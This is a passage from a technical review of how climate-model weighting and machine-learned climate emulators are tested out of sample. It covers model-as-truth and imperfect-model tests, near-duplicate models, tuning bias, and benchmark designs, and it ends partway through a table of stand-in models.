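The test can also help researchers decide which diagnostics to use. Brunner and colleagues used it this way for global warming in CMIP6. Of the diagnostics they examined, the temperature trend from 1980 to 2014 had the highest correlation with future warming, but it was also the noisiest. Runs of a single model differed in their trends about as much as different models did, so a model could get a high weight by chance.

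Brunner and colleagues' other four diagnostics were the spatial patterns of temperature and air pressure and the year-to-year variability of each. They varied the trend's share from 0% to 100%, split the remainder equally among the other four, and set $\sigma_D$ separately for each mix. They then scored every mix with the CRPS, treating each CMIP6 model as the truth in turn.

All the mixes tended to improve the median prediction, including the one that used only the trend. For mid-century, the median gain was as much as 25%, depending on the scenario and the mix. The mixes differed more in the cases where weighting made the prediction worse, and a balanced mix limited these losses best for mid-century. For the end of the century, mixes of the trend and other diagnostics had the best scores overall. Brunner and colleagues chose a 50% share for the trend.

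They then applied that mix to real observations. Under high emissions, the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 fell from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C, and the likely (66%) range narrowed by 13% to 3.1–4.6 °C. The best-fitting model had about four times its weight in a plain average, and the three worst had less than a twentieth of theirs. Most of the lowest-ranked models were among those that warm fastest.

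Herger, Abramowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Selecting a climate model subset to optimise key ensemble properties*, seem to have found the opposite. In their subset test, described earlier, a good match to the stand-in's average temperature carried over to the future, but a good match to its trend did not. Brunner and colleagues give the trend half the weight in their mix, which looks misplaced if the past trend doesn't help with the future.

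The designs explain most of the difference. Grusdt and colleagues distinguish between weighting models by their individual performance and choosing weights so that the combined average performs well. Brunner and colleagues do the first, weighting each model by its own fit and using the coverage check to keep the weights from becoming too concentrated. Herger and colleagues' search is closer to the second, because it looks for a group whose average matches the target, and errors within the group can cancel. This gives the search far more freedom to fit noise. There are 658,008 ways to choose five models from 40, and some of those groups will match a noisy trend by accident, a match that will not last if chance produced much of the trend.

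The good result for average temperature is also easier to achieve than it looks. A model that is 2 °C too warm today will probably still be too warm in 2080, so a subset that matches the present average starts with an advantage for any later period. Sanderson and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier out-of-sample test of a different method. Brunner and colleagues scored the change in temperature, which removes a constant offset. They also removed the global average from their temperature diagnostic, because a model's offset does not correlate with how much it will warm. Herger and colleagues' result for averages is therefore weak evidence about whether a good fit to the average would improve a prediction of warming.

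The results are compatible because the trend carries information about future warming, but one run's trend is also strongly affected by chance, and a method that fits it too closely will fit the chance variation too. *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* (Liang and colleagues, 2020) supports the claim that the trend is informative. It weighted CMIP6 simulations by the realism and independence of their global warming trends from 1970 to 2014, treated each historical simulation in turn as pseudo-observations, and found that the method performed well. It used a period ten years longer than Brunner and colleagues' and the global average, and both choices reduce the influence of chance. A direct comparison would need to run the subset search and the weighting formula on the same pseudo-observations and predict the same quantity.

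Using several diagnostics also helps avoid improving the estimates of one variable at the expense of others. *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, summarises a later study by Herger and colleagues on Australian rainfall. Optimising an ensemble for one variable made its estimates of other variables worse and its ranges too narrow. Optimising for several variables separately and merging the results improved both the estimates and the ranges. Grusdt and colleagues recommend using all the diagnostics together where possible, because in a toy example this gave a total error of 0.21, against 0.23 when they averaged separate sets of weights. That example measured only how well the average fitted known data, so it does not show which approach gives better ranges for the future.

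### Tuning and scoring on the same models

A researcher who tunes a method on a rotation and then reports its score from that same rotation will tend to overstate its skill. Each setting's score reflects both real skill and luck with the particular stand-ins, so the highest score is likely to include some good luck. Suppose five mixes of diagnostics all truly improve predictions by 10%, and chance shifts each measured gain independently by about 3 percentage points. The highest-scoring mix will show a gain of about 13.5% on average, although it is no better than the others.

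The coverage check has the same problem. If researchers choose the width so that 90% of the outcomes fall inside the range, the 90% figure is not evidence that the ranges are reliable. With 33 stand-ins and a true coverage of 80%, the measured coverage would also typically be off by about 7 percentage points, so two or three models can decide which width passes. The smallest width that passes is more likely to have passed partly by luck, and its coverage for a new model would probably be somewhat lower.

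The size of the effect depends on how many choices the researchers make. Sanderson and colleagues tuned only one width and chose a more cautious value than the one with the smallest error, so their 9–10% is unlikely to be far off. Brunner and colleagues tuned a width for every mix and then chose among the mixes, so their result could owe more to luck.

They dealt with this by running the second test described earlier, which used CMIP5 stand-ins that had played no part in the tuning. They excluded the CMIP6 models most directly related to each stand-in. The median gain was lower than in the CMIP6 rotation, and the risk of a loss was slightly higher. Tuning may account for some of the drop, but the CMIP5 models were also run with slightly different emissions scenarios, and several CMIP6 models warm considerably more than most CMIP5 models. The second test also included the independence weights,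 which the first had left out. It therefore gives a fairer estimate of skill, but it cannot show how much the tuning inflated the first test's results.

A nested rotation would separate these causes, because all the stand-ins come from the same ensemble. It puts one rotation inside another:

1. Remove one model, the outer stand-in, and set its past and future aside.
2. Run a complete rotation on the remaining models and use it to choose the width and the mix of diagnostics.
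3. Freeze those settings. Weight the remaining models by their fit to the outer stand-in's past, and predict its future.
4. Score that prediction, put the model back, and start again with the next one.

The outer stand-in never influences the settings used to predict it, so lucky tuning can't inflate the outer scores. Its close relatives have to be left out of the inner rotation too, or the settings will already be fitted to models much like it. With 33 models, each setting needs 33 × 32 = 1,056 inner predictions instead of 33, but these only reweight existing simulations. The inner rotations may give different widths for different stand-ins. A width that changes a lot when one model is left out is not well determined. The outer score measures how well the whole procedure performs, including the tuning, and the researchers can tune once more on all 33 models before they apply the method to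 real observations.

Some methods don't require tuning $\sigma_D$. In the combined approach that Grusdt and colleagues favour for predicting an average, researchers estimate the error size together with the weights. They still have to choose a prior, which states how likely they consider each set of weights before looking at the data, and the prior alone can narrow the projection. In an example with 38 CMIP6 models, the 90% range of the plain ensemble was 1.26 to 1.56 times as wide as the range from the prior weights alone. Grusdt and colleagues recommend reporting the projection from the prior weights next to the final one, so that readers can see how much of the narrowing comes from the data.

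They also say that researchers should always test whether weighting beats the plain ensemble, and suggest the model-as-truth test when the weights come from historical data. The weights in their example came from an independent estimate of climate sensitivity, so they checked them against past temperatures instead. From 1950 to 2014 the weighted and unweighted averages had almost the same error, 0.580 and 0.582 per year. They had expected this because climate sensitivity affects past warming much less than warming later this century.

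## Which simulations may stand in for reality

The score from a model-as-truth test depends on how closely the remaining models can match the stand-in. If they fit the stand-in's simulated past much better than they fit real measurements, the test is too easy and the score overstates the method's skill. If they fit it much worse, the test is harder than the intended application.

Abramowitz and colleagues say that the test is most informative when the models are about as similar to one another as they are to the observations. Researchers should judge that similarity on both the quantities the method uses and those it predicts. For example, if the model standing in for reality is a realistic distance from the other models in average temperature but not in warming trend, it gives a fair test of weights based on averages but not of weights based on trends.

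Researchers can check the criterion for the past by treating observations as one more model and measuring their distance from each simulation, since observations cover the same variables as a model's output. The result depends partly on which observational data set they use, because different records of the same quantity disagree. They can't check the criterion for the future, because nobody can measure how far the simulations are from the real climate of 2090.

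### When the distances match

A short calculation shows what the criterion assumes. Suppose each model's error has one part that all the models share, with typical size *b*, and another part of its own, with typical size *s*. The shared part cancels out in a comparison between two models but not in a comparison with observations. The typical squared distances are

$$d^2_{\text{model–model}} = 2s^2 \qquad\qquad d^2_{\text{model–observations}} = b^2 + s^2$$

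and they are equal when *b* = *s*. If the models had no shared error, they would scatter around the truth, and a stand-in would lie 1.4 times as far from the other models as the real climate does. The test would be too hard. If the shared error were twice the size of the individual errors, the real climate would lie 1.6 times as far from the models as a stand-in does, and the test would be too easy.

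Climate scientists have argued for both *b* = 0 and *b* = *s*. Gavin's point that the average stops improving after 10 or 15 models counts against *b* = 0, and Abramowitz and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis by Knutti and others with a similar result for CMIP3. Scientists who argue for *b* = *s* treat the real climate as one more draw from the distribution that produced the models. Half the variance of each model's error then comes from the shared part, so the errors of two independent models have a correlation of 0.5. On this view, leaving out one model at a time is a fair test, provided that the models are independent.

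### Near-duplicates

CMIP models are often not independent. When one of them is treated as the truth, closely related models can match its simulated past far better than any model matches the observed record.

Adding an exact copy of model A to the invented four-model ensemble shows how much this matters. Both A and its copy have past warming of 0.6 K and future warming of 1.4 K. Each of the five models then serves as the truth in turn, with the same weighting formula and width of 0.2 K as before. The table gives the error of the central estimate in each round.

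| Stand-in | Four models, equal weights (K) | Four models, weighted (K) | Five models, equal weights (K) | Five models, weighted (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Copy of A | – | – | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| RMSE | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

Weighting now appears to cut the RMSE by 45%, from 0.65 to 0.36 K, compared with 32% when there were four models. Most of the extra gain comes from the rounds in which A or its copy is the truth. When A is the truth, the copy matches A's past exactly and gets 72% of the total weight, so the prediction is 1.54 K and the error falls from 0.51 to 0.14 K.

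The method itself has not improved. When B is the truth, it does worse than before because A and its copy pull the prediction down towards 1.4 K. With real observations, the copy would help only if the real climate behaved like model A.

The formula in this example has no term for independence, but adding one would not fix the rounds in which A is the truth. A is then outside the ensemble, so its copy has no near neighbour there and keeps its full weight.

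Researchers can instead remove the stand-in's relatives before each round. In the example, they would leave out the copy when A is the truth, and A when the copy is. The apparent gain falls from 45% to 36%, with an RMSE of 0.47 K against 0.74 K for equal weights. The gain is still above 32% because the favourable round for A counts twice in the average, and because A and its copy both take part when B, C or D is the truth. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest eliminating obvious duplicates before the test. Here that would remove the copy altogether and restore the original 32%.

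Real models are seldom exact copies, so researchers need a rule for deciding which are too close. Sanderson and colleagues used 12 diagnostics to measure the distance between every pair of models and between each model and the observations. In each round, they dropped any model that was closer to the stand-in than the best model in the archive was to the observations. No remaining model could then fit the stand-in better than the best model fits the real climate, at least on the combined measure.

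This test is stricter than their independence weighting, because it excludes some pairs of models that the weighting hardly discounts. The weighting uses a similarity width of 0.48 times the distance between the best model and the observations. Two models separated by exactly the cut-off distance would have a similarity score of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the weighting would treat them as practically unrelated. At half that distance, the score is about 0.34.

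Sanderson and colleagues say that the rule only partly addresses the problem. It limits how close the nearest model can be, but it doesn't make the typical distance match. It also relies on the models' simulated present-day climate. Two models that share much of their code can differ in that climate and still respond alike to greenhouse gases, and the rule would keep such a pair in the test. Researchers who test machine-learned projections sometimes group models by ancestry instead and hold out whole families together.

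The choice of which simulations stand in for reality affects the results, as it did for Knutti and colleagues' Arctic width. Near-duplicates are less likely to explain the improvement that Sanderson and colleagues measured for North America, because the team had first removed closely related models.

### Stand-ins from a newer generation

Even without duplicates, the models in one CMIP round have much in common, because centres built them at about the same time, with similar knowledge and the same estimates of past emissions. An imperfect-model test uses models from outside the ensemble to stand in for reality, as Brunner and colleagues did with CMIP5 models in their second test.

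O'Reilly and colleagues took the opposite approach. The five methods in their blind test were built mostly on CMIP5 models, while all 125 simulations standing in for reality came from CMIP6. The test grew out of an earlier comparison, in which research groups applied six such methods to real observations of Europe. The methods gave broadly similar central estimates but very different ranges, and real observations could not show which range to trust.

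CMIP6 stand-ins are harder to predict than CMIP5 ones for several reasons. The newer models represent some processes better, including clouds of supercooled droplets and the effect of aerosols on clouds. They use slightly different estimates of past and future emissions, and some warm more than any CMIP5 model. O'Reilly and colleagues argue that such differences partly reproduce the gap between models and the real world.

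The five methods use the stand-in's past in different ways:

| Method | Simulations it adjusts | How it uses the pseudo-observations | Can the result leave the original range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REA | CMIP5 models | Weights models by their fit to the past of the variable being predicted, and by closeness to the ensemble average | No |
| CALL | Many runs of one model | Rescales the average change and the spread to fit the past | Yes |
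| ClimWIP | CMIP5 models | Weights models by their fit on seven diagnostics and by their independence | No |
| KCC | CMIP5 models | Starts from the spread of the models' responses and updates it with the stand-in's warming since 1860 | No |
| ASK | CMIP5 models | Multiplies the models' average response by the factor that best fits the past | Yes |

ClimWIP is an updated version of the weighting scheme that Knutti and colleagues used for Arctic sea ice. KCC is a Bayesian method that uses the models' responses to greenhouse gases and other influences as a prior distribution, and combines it with the pseudo-observations after allowing for internal variability. ASK scales the models' projected responses. If the models simulated 1.0 K of past warming from greenhouse gases and the stand-in's record implied 1.2 K, ASK would raise the projected greenhouse response by 20%.

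The last column of the table matters most for stand-ins that warm strongly. In the worked example, no set of weights could move the prediction outside the range of the remaining models, but scaling methods do not have that limit.

Each group predicted changes in summer and winter temperature and precipitation between 1995–2014 and 2041–2060 under high emissions, for northern Europe, central Europe and the Mediterranean. That makes 12 predictions per method for each of the 125 stand-ins, or about 7,500 in all.

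### What the five methods gained and lost

The clearest gains were for summer temperature, where the adjusted projections generally had a lower RMSE and a better CRPS than the unadjusted ones in all three regions. Methods that didn't help usually did little harm. In central Europe, for instance, REA and ClimWIP barely changed the RMSE. The exception was CALL, which made the predictions clearly worse in the Mediterranean. O'Reilly and colleagues considered the general improvement important because the groups had worked blind.

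The effects on the predicted ranges were mixed. CALL made the overconfident projections of summer temperature more reliable in northern and central Europe, and ClimWIP did so in the Mediterranean. REA made the overconfidence worse in northern and central Europe. One likely reason is that REA assumes the truth lies near the ensemble average and gives outlying models less weight, which is close to assuming *b* = 0. That assumption works poorly when many of the stand-ins are outliers.

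Projections of winter temperature improved less. Most methods lowered the error and reduced overconfidence in the Mediterranean, but the gains in northern and central Europe were smaller. REA made the projections worse in all three regions, though the largest decline in any one region came from ASK in northern Europe.

None of the methods usefully improved rainfall projections. In summer most of them scored about the same as the unadjusted projection, and ASK did substantially worse in central Europe and the Mediterranean. In winter several methods noticeably reduced accuracy, particularly in northern Europe. O'Reilly and colleagues advise treating adjusted rainfall projections outside the tropics with caution, since they may be less accurate than unadjusted ones.

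O'Reilly and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between temperature and rainfall. First, the climate signal is weaker for rainfall, compared with chance variation. By some estimates, summer warming in Europe has already emerged from year-to-year noise, so the past record helps show how strongly a stand-in responds. The rainfall signal is much weaker. Second, rainfall changes in Europe depend heavily on shifts in atmospheric circulation, which none of the five methods directly constrains. Real observations do show a drying trend in Europe that might have been expected to help, and O'Reilly and colleagues say that the methods' failure to use it needs investigation.

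A check by O'Reilly and colleagues supports the first explanation. They correlated each method's 125 central predictions with the 125 withheld outcomes. The correlation was positive for summer temperature, and for winter temperature in most methods, so these methods partly predicted which stand-ins would warm more. For rainfall, the correlation was generally lower, and it was negative for many combinations of method and region. A method with a negative correlation tends to shift the prediction the wrong way, and would do better without using past data.

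### Combining the methods

O'Reilly and colleagues also pooled the five methods by combining 5,000 equally likely outcomes from each method's projection into one set of 25,000. They then ranked the five methods and the pooled set by accuracy in each region.

For summer temperature, the mixture had the best average rank across the three regions on both RMSE and CRPS. It performed about as well as the best single method in northern and central Europe, and it had a lower RMSE than any single method in the Mediterranean. For winter temperature, it had the best average rank by CRPS. It was not the most accurate method in every region, and for winter rainfall in northern Europe it did worse than the unadjusted mixture.

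Pooling helps partly because the methods make different mistakes. The correlation between the central predictions of two methods was below about 0.7 in most cases, so some of their errors cancelled. Pooling also widens the range, which helps when the individual ranges are too narrow. In a reliable projection, about 1% of outcomes should lie above the 99th percentile. The share was far higher for individual methods, especially for temperature, but about 1% for the mixture in almost all cases. CALL and ASK produced this improvement for summer temperature because they can predict more warming than the models they start from.

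The ranking shows the order of the methods but not the size of the gaps between them. Unlike the weights in a tuned combination, the mixture's equal shares were set by a simple rule without using the 125 outcomes, so its good result is harder to dismiss as luck.

### Hot stand-ins

Climate sensitivity accounts for much of the variation in the results. O'Reilly and colleagues split the 125 simulations into 38 with climate sensitivity within the CMIP5 range and 87 with sensitivity above it. The adjusted projections improved on the unadjusted ones in both groups. Errors were smaller in the group of 38, whose simulations already resembled the CMIP5 models. The relative gain in CRPS was much larger in the group of 87, because the methods could detect a strong past warming signal and the unadjusted projections had larger errors to correct. The overconfidence also came mainly from these 87.

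The 87 simulations from hot models make up 70% of the sample, but only 27% of the models in Carbon Brief's count are hot. The shares can differ because the test counted runs, not models, and a centre with a very sensitive model may have submitted dozens of runs. The average over all 125 simulations therefore gives hot models much more influence than their number justifies. O'Reilly and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the 125 cases as if each were separate evidence. Runs of one model share its sensitivity, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

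Applying the methods to real observations suggests that the hot stand-ins were less realistic than the others. The adjustments to summer temperature were fairly modest, and much smaller than for many of the stand-ins. O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that the observed record is more consistent with the unadjusted CMIP5-era projections than many of the CMIP6 simulations are. Many stand-ins were therefore too far from the ensemble to meet the criterion of similar distances. The smaller gains in the group of 38 are probably a better guide to what these methods achieve for the real Europe.

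The 87 hot simulations are still useful because they show how the methods would behave if the climate turned out to be much more sensitive than the CMIP5 models suggest. Even for these simulations, most of the withheld changes fell within the range of the CMIP5 projections, so a weighting method could have predicted them if the stand-in's past had led it to give more weight to the right models.

The test was also easier than reality because several CMIP6 models are direct successors of CMIP5 models, so the stand-ins were not entirely independent of the ensemble. Brunner and colleagues had excluded direct relatives, but O'Reilly and colleagues kept them for simplicity and to treat all five methods alike. Experiments with ClimWIP suggested that keeping relatives might raise the median gain by a few percentage points but also increase the risk of a loss. O'Reilly and colleagues judged the overall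 effect small, and did not report the same check for the other four methods.

The two generations can also share errors that do not come from common ancestry. Almost all current models fail to reproduce the recent lack of warming in the eastern Pacific, and the observed pattern there may be holding back feedbacks that could strengthen later. If both the ensemble and the stand-ins have this fault, the test cannot show how much it matters.

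### Many runs of the same stand-in

A method may do well on one simulation of a stand-in by luck, because chance affects both the simulated past and the simulated future. Li, Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *What aspect of model performance is the most relevant*, dealt with this by using large ensembles, each made up of many runs of one model. They used them to study which features of the past are worth using to weight models when predicting summer temperature in China.

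Li and colleagues took 25 CMIP6 models and chose three as stand-ins for reality, to cover the range of climate sensitivity: CanESM5 (high sensitivity, 50 runs), EC-Earth3 (middle, 18 runs) and MIROC6 (low, 50 runs). They call this an imperfect-model test, but the stand-ins come from the same generation as the other models, so in the sense used here it is an ordinary model-as-truth test with unusually many runs per stand-in.

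For each stand-in they worked as follows:

1. Take one run and treat its temperatures from 1971 to 2014 as pseudo-observations.
2. Weight the other 24 models by their fit to that run and their independence from one another.
3. Draw 5,000 projections for 2041–2060 from the 24 models, in proportion to the weights.
4. Repeat with every other run of the same stand-in and pool the draws. For CanESM5 this gives 250,000.
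5. Compare the pooled distribution with the actual futures of all the stand-in's runs.

Three scores measure whether weighting helped, and a positive score means that it did. The bias score is the reduction in the error of the median, and the width score is the reduction in the mismatch between the 5–95% ranges. The overlap score is the increase in the overlap between the two distributions, where an overlap of 1 is a perfect match.

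They compared several measures of past fit. Weighting on the map of average summer temperature brought no significant improvement, and it reduced the bias least when the stand-in was CanESM5 or MIROC6, whose warming was far from that of the other models. This agrees with the earlier doubts about Herger and colleagues' result for averages. Weighting on the trend in average summer temperature over China worked best, and combining the two measures gave results in between.

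The gain from weighting depended on which model stood in for reality. CanESM5 warmed so much that the unweighted projection was 1.34 °C too cool. Weighting on the regional trend reduced the error to about 1.1 °C, a bias score of 0.24, and raised the overlap by 0.1. For MIROC6, weighting lowered the median towards the model's own value and narrowed the range considerably. EC-Earth3 lay in the middle of the ensemble, so there was little bias to remove, and weighting mainly narrowed the range. Brunner and colleagues and O'Reilly and colleagues also found larger gains for stand-ins further from the ensemble.

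The area over which Li and colleagues calculated the trend also mattered:

- The global trend gave uneven results. With CanESM5 as the truth, the overlap improved in western China, but it changed little or got worse in the south-east. With EC-Earth3 as the truth, the global trend made the projection more uncertain.
- The trend over the whole of China gave more uniform gains across the country. Separate trends for eastern and western China did almost as well.
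- The trend in each grid cell, about 2.5 degrees across, brought very little improvement.

Li and colleagues conclude that a useful measure has to show the model's response to greenhouse gases clearly above the noise and has to relate to the future change of interest. The trend in one grid cell fails the first condition because chance affects it strongly. Average temperature fails the second because it has little connection with how much a model will warm. The global trend meets the first but can miss processes that matter regionally, such as the East Asian monsoon.

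The 118 runs are good evidence about the effect of chance, but they are much weaker evidence about how the method performs across models, because they come from only three. Li and colleagues chose two of the three for their high and low sensitivity, where weighting has the most to correct. They compared each run with all 24 remaining models, so any close relatives of the model standing in for reality stayed in the test.

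They then weighted all 25 models with real observations. Summers in China warmed by 0.27 °C per decade from 1971 to 2014, with a standard error of 0.043 °C. To allow for that uncertainty, they drew 100 possible trends from a normal distribution and calculated weights for each. The weighted models project a median warming of 2.3 °C by 2041–2060, only 0.04 °C below the unweighted median. The 5–95% range is 1.67–2.9 °C, 38% narrower than without weighting, mostly because the upper end came down.

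The test predicts a small change in the median, because the observed trend is not an outlier among the models and the real case therefore resembles EC-Earth3 more than CanESM5. Li and colleagues express high confidence in the narrower range, but it has weaker support. Their width score improves as the projection narrows towards the spread among runs of a single model. That spread comes only from internal variability, so it is too narrow for someone who doesn't know which model is right. A direct check would count how often the stand-in's future fell inside the weighted range, but three stand-in models are too few to settle that.

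## Tests of machine-learned climate projections

The methods described so far choose among or rescale futures that physical climate models have already simulated, while a machine-learned climate model generates a new one. Researchers adjust a neural network, a program with a very large number of tunable values, until it reproduces climate data, and then give it a scenario of future emissions. They also call checks on these networks "perfect-model tests", although these checks don't involve weighting an ensemble. Researchers train the network on the stand-in model's past and score how well it extrapolates to a warmer climate.

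Learned models need such a test more than physical ones do. In a physical model, warming follows from equations for radiation, clouds and the movement of heat, and nobody trains the model to produce a particular future temperature. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore apply the perfect-model part of ClimateBench v2.0 only to learned models. They warn that a network can easily match present-day statistics through shortcuts, such as memorising how temperature and emissions rose together, which fail when emissions follow a new path. Physical models have a milder version of this risk because modellers fit many of their approximate formulas to limited observations.

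Two models can reproduce the same past warming but project different future warming, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in both models warming equals a response *r* multiplied by the total forcing, and that greenhouse gases have so far added 3.0 watts per square metre. In the first model, aerosols have offset 0.5 of this, leaving 2.5, so *r* must be 0.48 K per watt per square metre to match an observed warming of 1.2 K. In the second, aerosols have offset 1.5, leaving 1.5, so *r* must be 0.8. If greenhouse forcing then rises to 5.0 and the aerosols disappear, the first model warms by 2.4 K and the second by 4.0 K.

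If aerosol cooling had always grown in proportion to greenhouse forcing, a network could not learn the right value of *r* from past data. The two have not always grown in proportion, but the ambiguity is still large. Watson-Parris and colleagues fitted a simple climate model to one CMIP6 model's simulated temperatures up to 2014, and the implied warming by 2050 still ranged over almost 1 K.

### Networks that learn from simulated futures

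One way to reduce the ambiguity is to train the networks on simulated futures first. Immorlano, Eyring and colleagues (2023), in *Transferring climate change physical knowledge*, did this with 22 CMIP6 models and three emissions scenarios. They tested the method as follows:

1. Train one network for each model and scenario, 66 in all, on the years 1850 to 2098. The input is one number per year, the carbon dioxide concentration that would have the same effect as all greenhouse gases and aerosols together. The output is a map of that year's surface temperature.
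2. Leave out one climate model and take the 21 networks that learned from the others under the same scenario.
3. Continue training those networks on the left-out model's temperatures from 1850 to 2022. This second stage, called fine-tuning, used adjustments one fortieth as large as the first, so that the networks would keep most of what they had learned.
4. Project 2023 to 2098 with all 21 networks, average the results, and compare the average with the left-out model's own future.
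5. Repeat for every model and scenario.

Under the middle scenario, the mean absolute error for 2081–2098 was 0.28 °C. Immorlano and colleagues do not report the error of the natural baseline, the plain average of the other 21 models. Readers can estimate it from the paper's results by taking the midpoint of each predicted range, removing the listed error to recover the left-out model's warming, and comparing that warming with the average of the other models.

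| Scenario (W/m²) | Mean error, fine-tuned networks (°C) | Largest underestimate (°C) | Largest overestimate (°C) | Mean error, plain average, estimated (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| 7.0 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.7 |
| 8.5 | 0.48 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.9 |

Fine-tuning on the past removed about half to two thirds of the error. The 0.48 °C error for the highest scenario is the average of the 22 errors that Immorlano and colleagues list. Their summary line gives 0.29 °C, apparently because its rows and columns are swapped.

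Near-duplicates could be a bigger problem here than in a test of weights, because each network has already learned the whole future of one climate model. If that model is a close relative of the left-out one, the network starts close to the correct projection. Immorlano and colleagues repeated the test without any model that shared the left-out model's atmospheric component. When the Australian model ACCESS-CM2 was the truth, for example, they also removed a British and a Korean model. The results stayed about the same. Shared ancestry also did not make every model easy to predict. The two largest errors under the middle scenario were for CMCC-CM2-SR5 and NorESM2-MM, whose atmospheres descend from the same American model. The networks projected too little warming for one and too much for the other.

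The predictions tended to be worst for models that warm abruptly after 1990. Immorlano and colleagues suspect that their simple treatment of aerosols is the cause. Their network receives a single number per year, so it can't distinguish a rise in forcing caused by increasing greenhouse gases from one caused by declining aerosols. They also used only one run of each model, so some of the error is due to chance.

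After fine-tuning on real temperatures, the networks projected warming of 2.61 °C above the 1850–1900 average by 2098 under the middle scenario, compared with 2.98 °C for the plain CMIP6 average. Their 5–95% range for 2081–2098 was 0.65 °C wide, 54% narrower than the IPCC's range for almost the same period.

The errors in the test do not support a range as narrow as 0.65 °C. A range of that width, centred on the central prediction for each left-out model, contains the true outcome for 13 of the 22 models, but a 90% range should contain about 20. Covering 20 would take a range about 0.9 °C wide. That is still about a third narrower than the IPCC's, so the method appears to add information, but less than one would infer from the headline figure.

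The published range is too narrow because it measures only the spread among the networks' projections. After fine-tuning on the same record, the networks project nearly the same warming whichever climate model they were first trained on. If the record biases all their projections in the same direction, the range doesn't include that error.

The test was also easier than the real application because the networks had 173 years of the left-out model's past. Real observations before 1979 were too patchy, so in the application the networks had only 1979 to 2022, and Immorlano and colleagues held back four of those years for checking. To compensate, they made the fine-tuning adjustments four times as large, a setting they had not tested in the rotation. The difference may not matter much, because in the simulations the warming signal that the networks use becomes clear only around 2000 to 2005.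 Repeating the rotation with 1979–2022 alone would show whether it matters. Immorlano and colleagues also describe the rotation as a way to find the right amount of transfer between simulations and observations, so they may have done some of the tuning and scoring on the same left-out models.

Immorlano and colleagues also tested networks trained only on real observations, without any simulated futures. These networks reproduced past temperatures accurately, but their projections of future temperatures disagreed with CMIP6, so the researchers consider them unrealistic. Disagreement with CMIP6 is weaker evidence than a score against a known future.

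### Emulators that learn only from the past

Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2026) obtained such a score in *GCMagicc v1*. GCMagicc is an emulator, a fast program that imitates much slower climate models. It produces monthly maps of ten variables, including temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind, and simulates a century in about 90 seconds on eight processor cores. Its training data come from 32 CMIP6 models and from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a weather model.

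An emulator that could learn the climate's response from ERA5 alone would avoid many of the biases of climate models. Meinshausen and colleagues tried this with one whose only inputs are the season and the separate forcings, such as greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanoes and the sun. It projected a relatively narrow range of future warming, which they note a reader could mistake for evidence that observations greatly reduce the uncertainty.

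To check, they trained the same version on one CMIP6 model's historical run, projected that model's future, and compared the projection with the model's own simulation. They repeated this for other models and called the mismatch "considerable". Combining these errors with the ERA5-based forecast made its range comparable to the IPCC's assessed range, so the apparent gain in precision disappeared.

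The original range was narrow because all the emulator's runs shared one learned response to forcing. They differed only in the random inputs that imitate internal variability, so their spread didn't account for errors in the response itself. Meinshausen and colleagues used the perfect-model errors to estimate this missing uncertainty. The test therefore helped them decide how wide the range should be, as well as judge the emulator. The calculation above for Immorlano and colleagues' networks applies the same idea.

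Meinshausen and colleagues gave the emulator two more inputs for their main projections, smoothed global temperature and the rate at which the planet takes up heat. Both come from MAGICC, a simple climate model calibrated to the IPCC's assessed ranges. Because the amount of global warming is an input, the emulator's agreement with the IPCC on global warming is not evidence of skill. Its task is to work out what a given amount of global warming means for each region and variable.

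They tested that task by withholding different parts of the simulations:

| Withheld from training | What the emulator still learns from | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| The 4.5 W/m² scenario, for every model | Higher and lower scenarios from many of the same models | Interpolation between scenarios |
| The 8.5 W/m² scenario and a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide | Mostly milder scenarios from the same models | Extrapolation to stronger forcing |
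| Future scenarios of the British model UKESM1-0-LL and the Japanese MIROC family | Those models' pasts and other models' futures | Transfer from one model to another |

The separate emulators trained on only one model's past have a harder task than any of these, because their training data include no future climate.

Meinshausen and colleagues scored the results with the energy distance, which extends the CRPS to several variables. They divided the distance between the emulator and its target model by the typical distance between that target and a randomly chosen other CMIP6 model. A score below 1 means the emulator resembles its target more closely than another climate model typically does. For the withheld 4.5 W/m² scenario, the median score was 0.013 for global averages over time, where the emulator receives the long-term temperature as an input. It was 1.6 for the link between El Niño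 and rainfall, so another climate model typically matched the target better than the emulator did. Meinshausen and colleagues regard this hold-out as a test of fidelity, not extrapolation, because the emulator was trained on scenarios with lower and higher forcing.

The transfer to UKESM1-0-LL and the MIROC family is closer to the real problem, because ERA5 also covers the past but not the future. On average, the emulator matched both better than a random other climate model would. But it again received global warming as an input. The list of training runs also includes idealised experiments from these models, such as a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The emulator could learn from these how the withheld models respond to extreme forcing, but nobody can run such experiments on the real Earth.

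Related models complicate this test as well. The 32 models include five versions of EC-Earth3 and five of NASA's GISS model, so averaging the results of 32 rounds would count those two designs ten times. Holding out one version of EC-Earth3 would also leave four others that reveal most of its behaviour. Meinshausen and colleagues therefore also ran a leave-one-family-out test. They sorted the models into 13 families and trained one additional historical-only emulator for each, holding out the whole family. An average over 13 rounds is noisier than one over 32, but the rounds are more independent.

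### A shared benchmark

These two studies differ in the data available to the networks, the length of the past record and the scores, so comparing their published errors does not show which method is better. Watson-Parris and colleagues propose a common task. In the first version of their benchmark, emulators had to reproduce withheld simulations from the climate model they were trained on. In the second, a learned model trains on a climate model's historical output and predicts that model's daily temperature and precipitation under the 4.5 W/m² scenario.

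Three CMIP6 models play the part of the truth:

| Stand-in | Climate sensitivity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CESM2 | about 5.2 K | Required |
| MPI-ESM | about 3.6 K | Optional |
| GISS ModelE2 | about 2.3 K | Optional |

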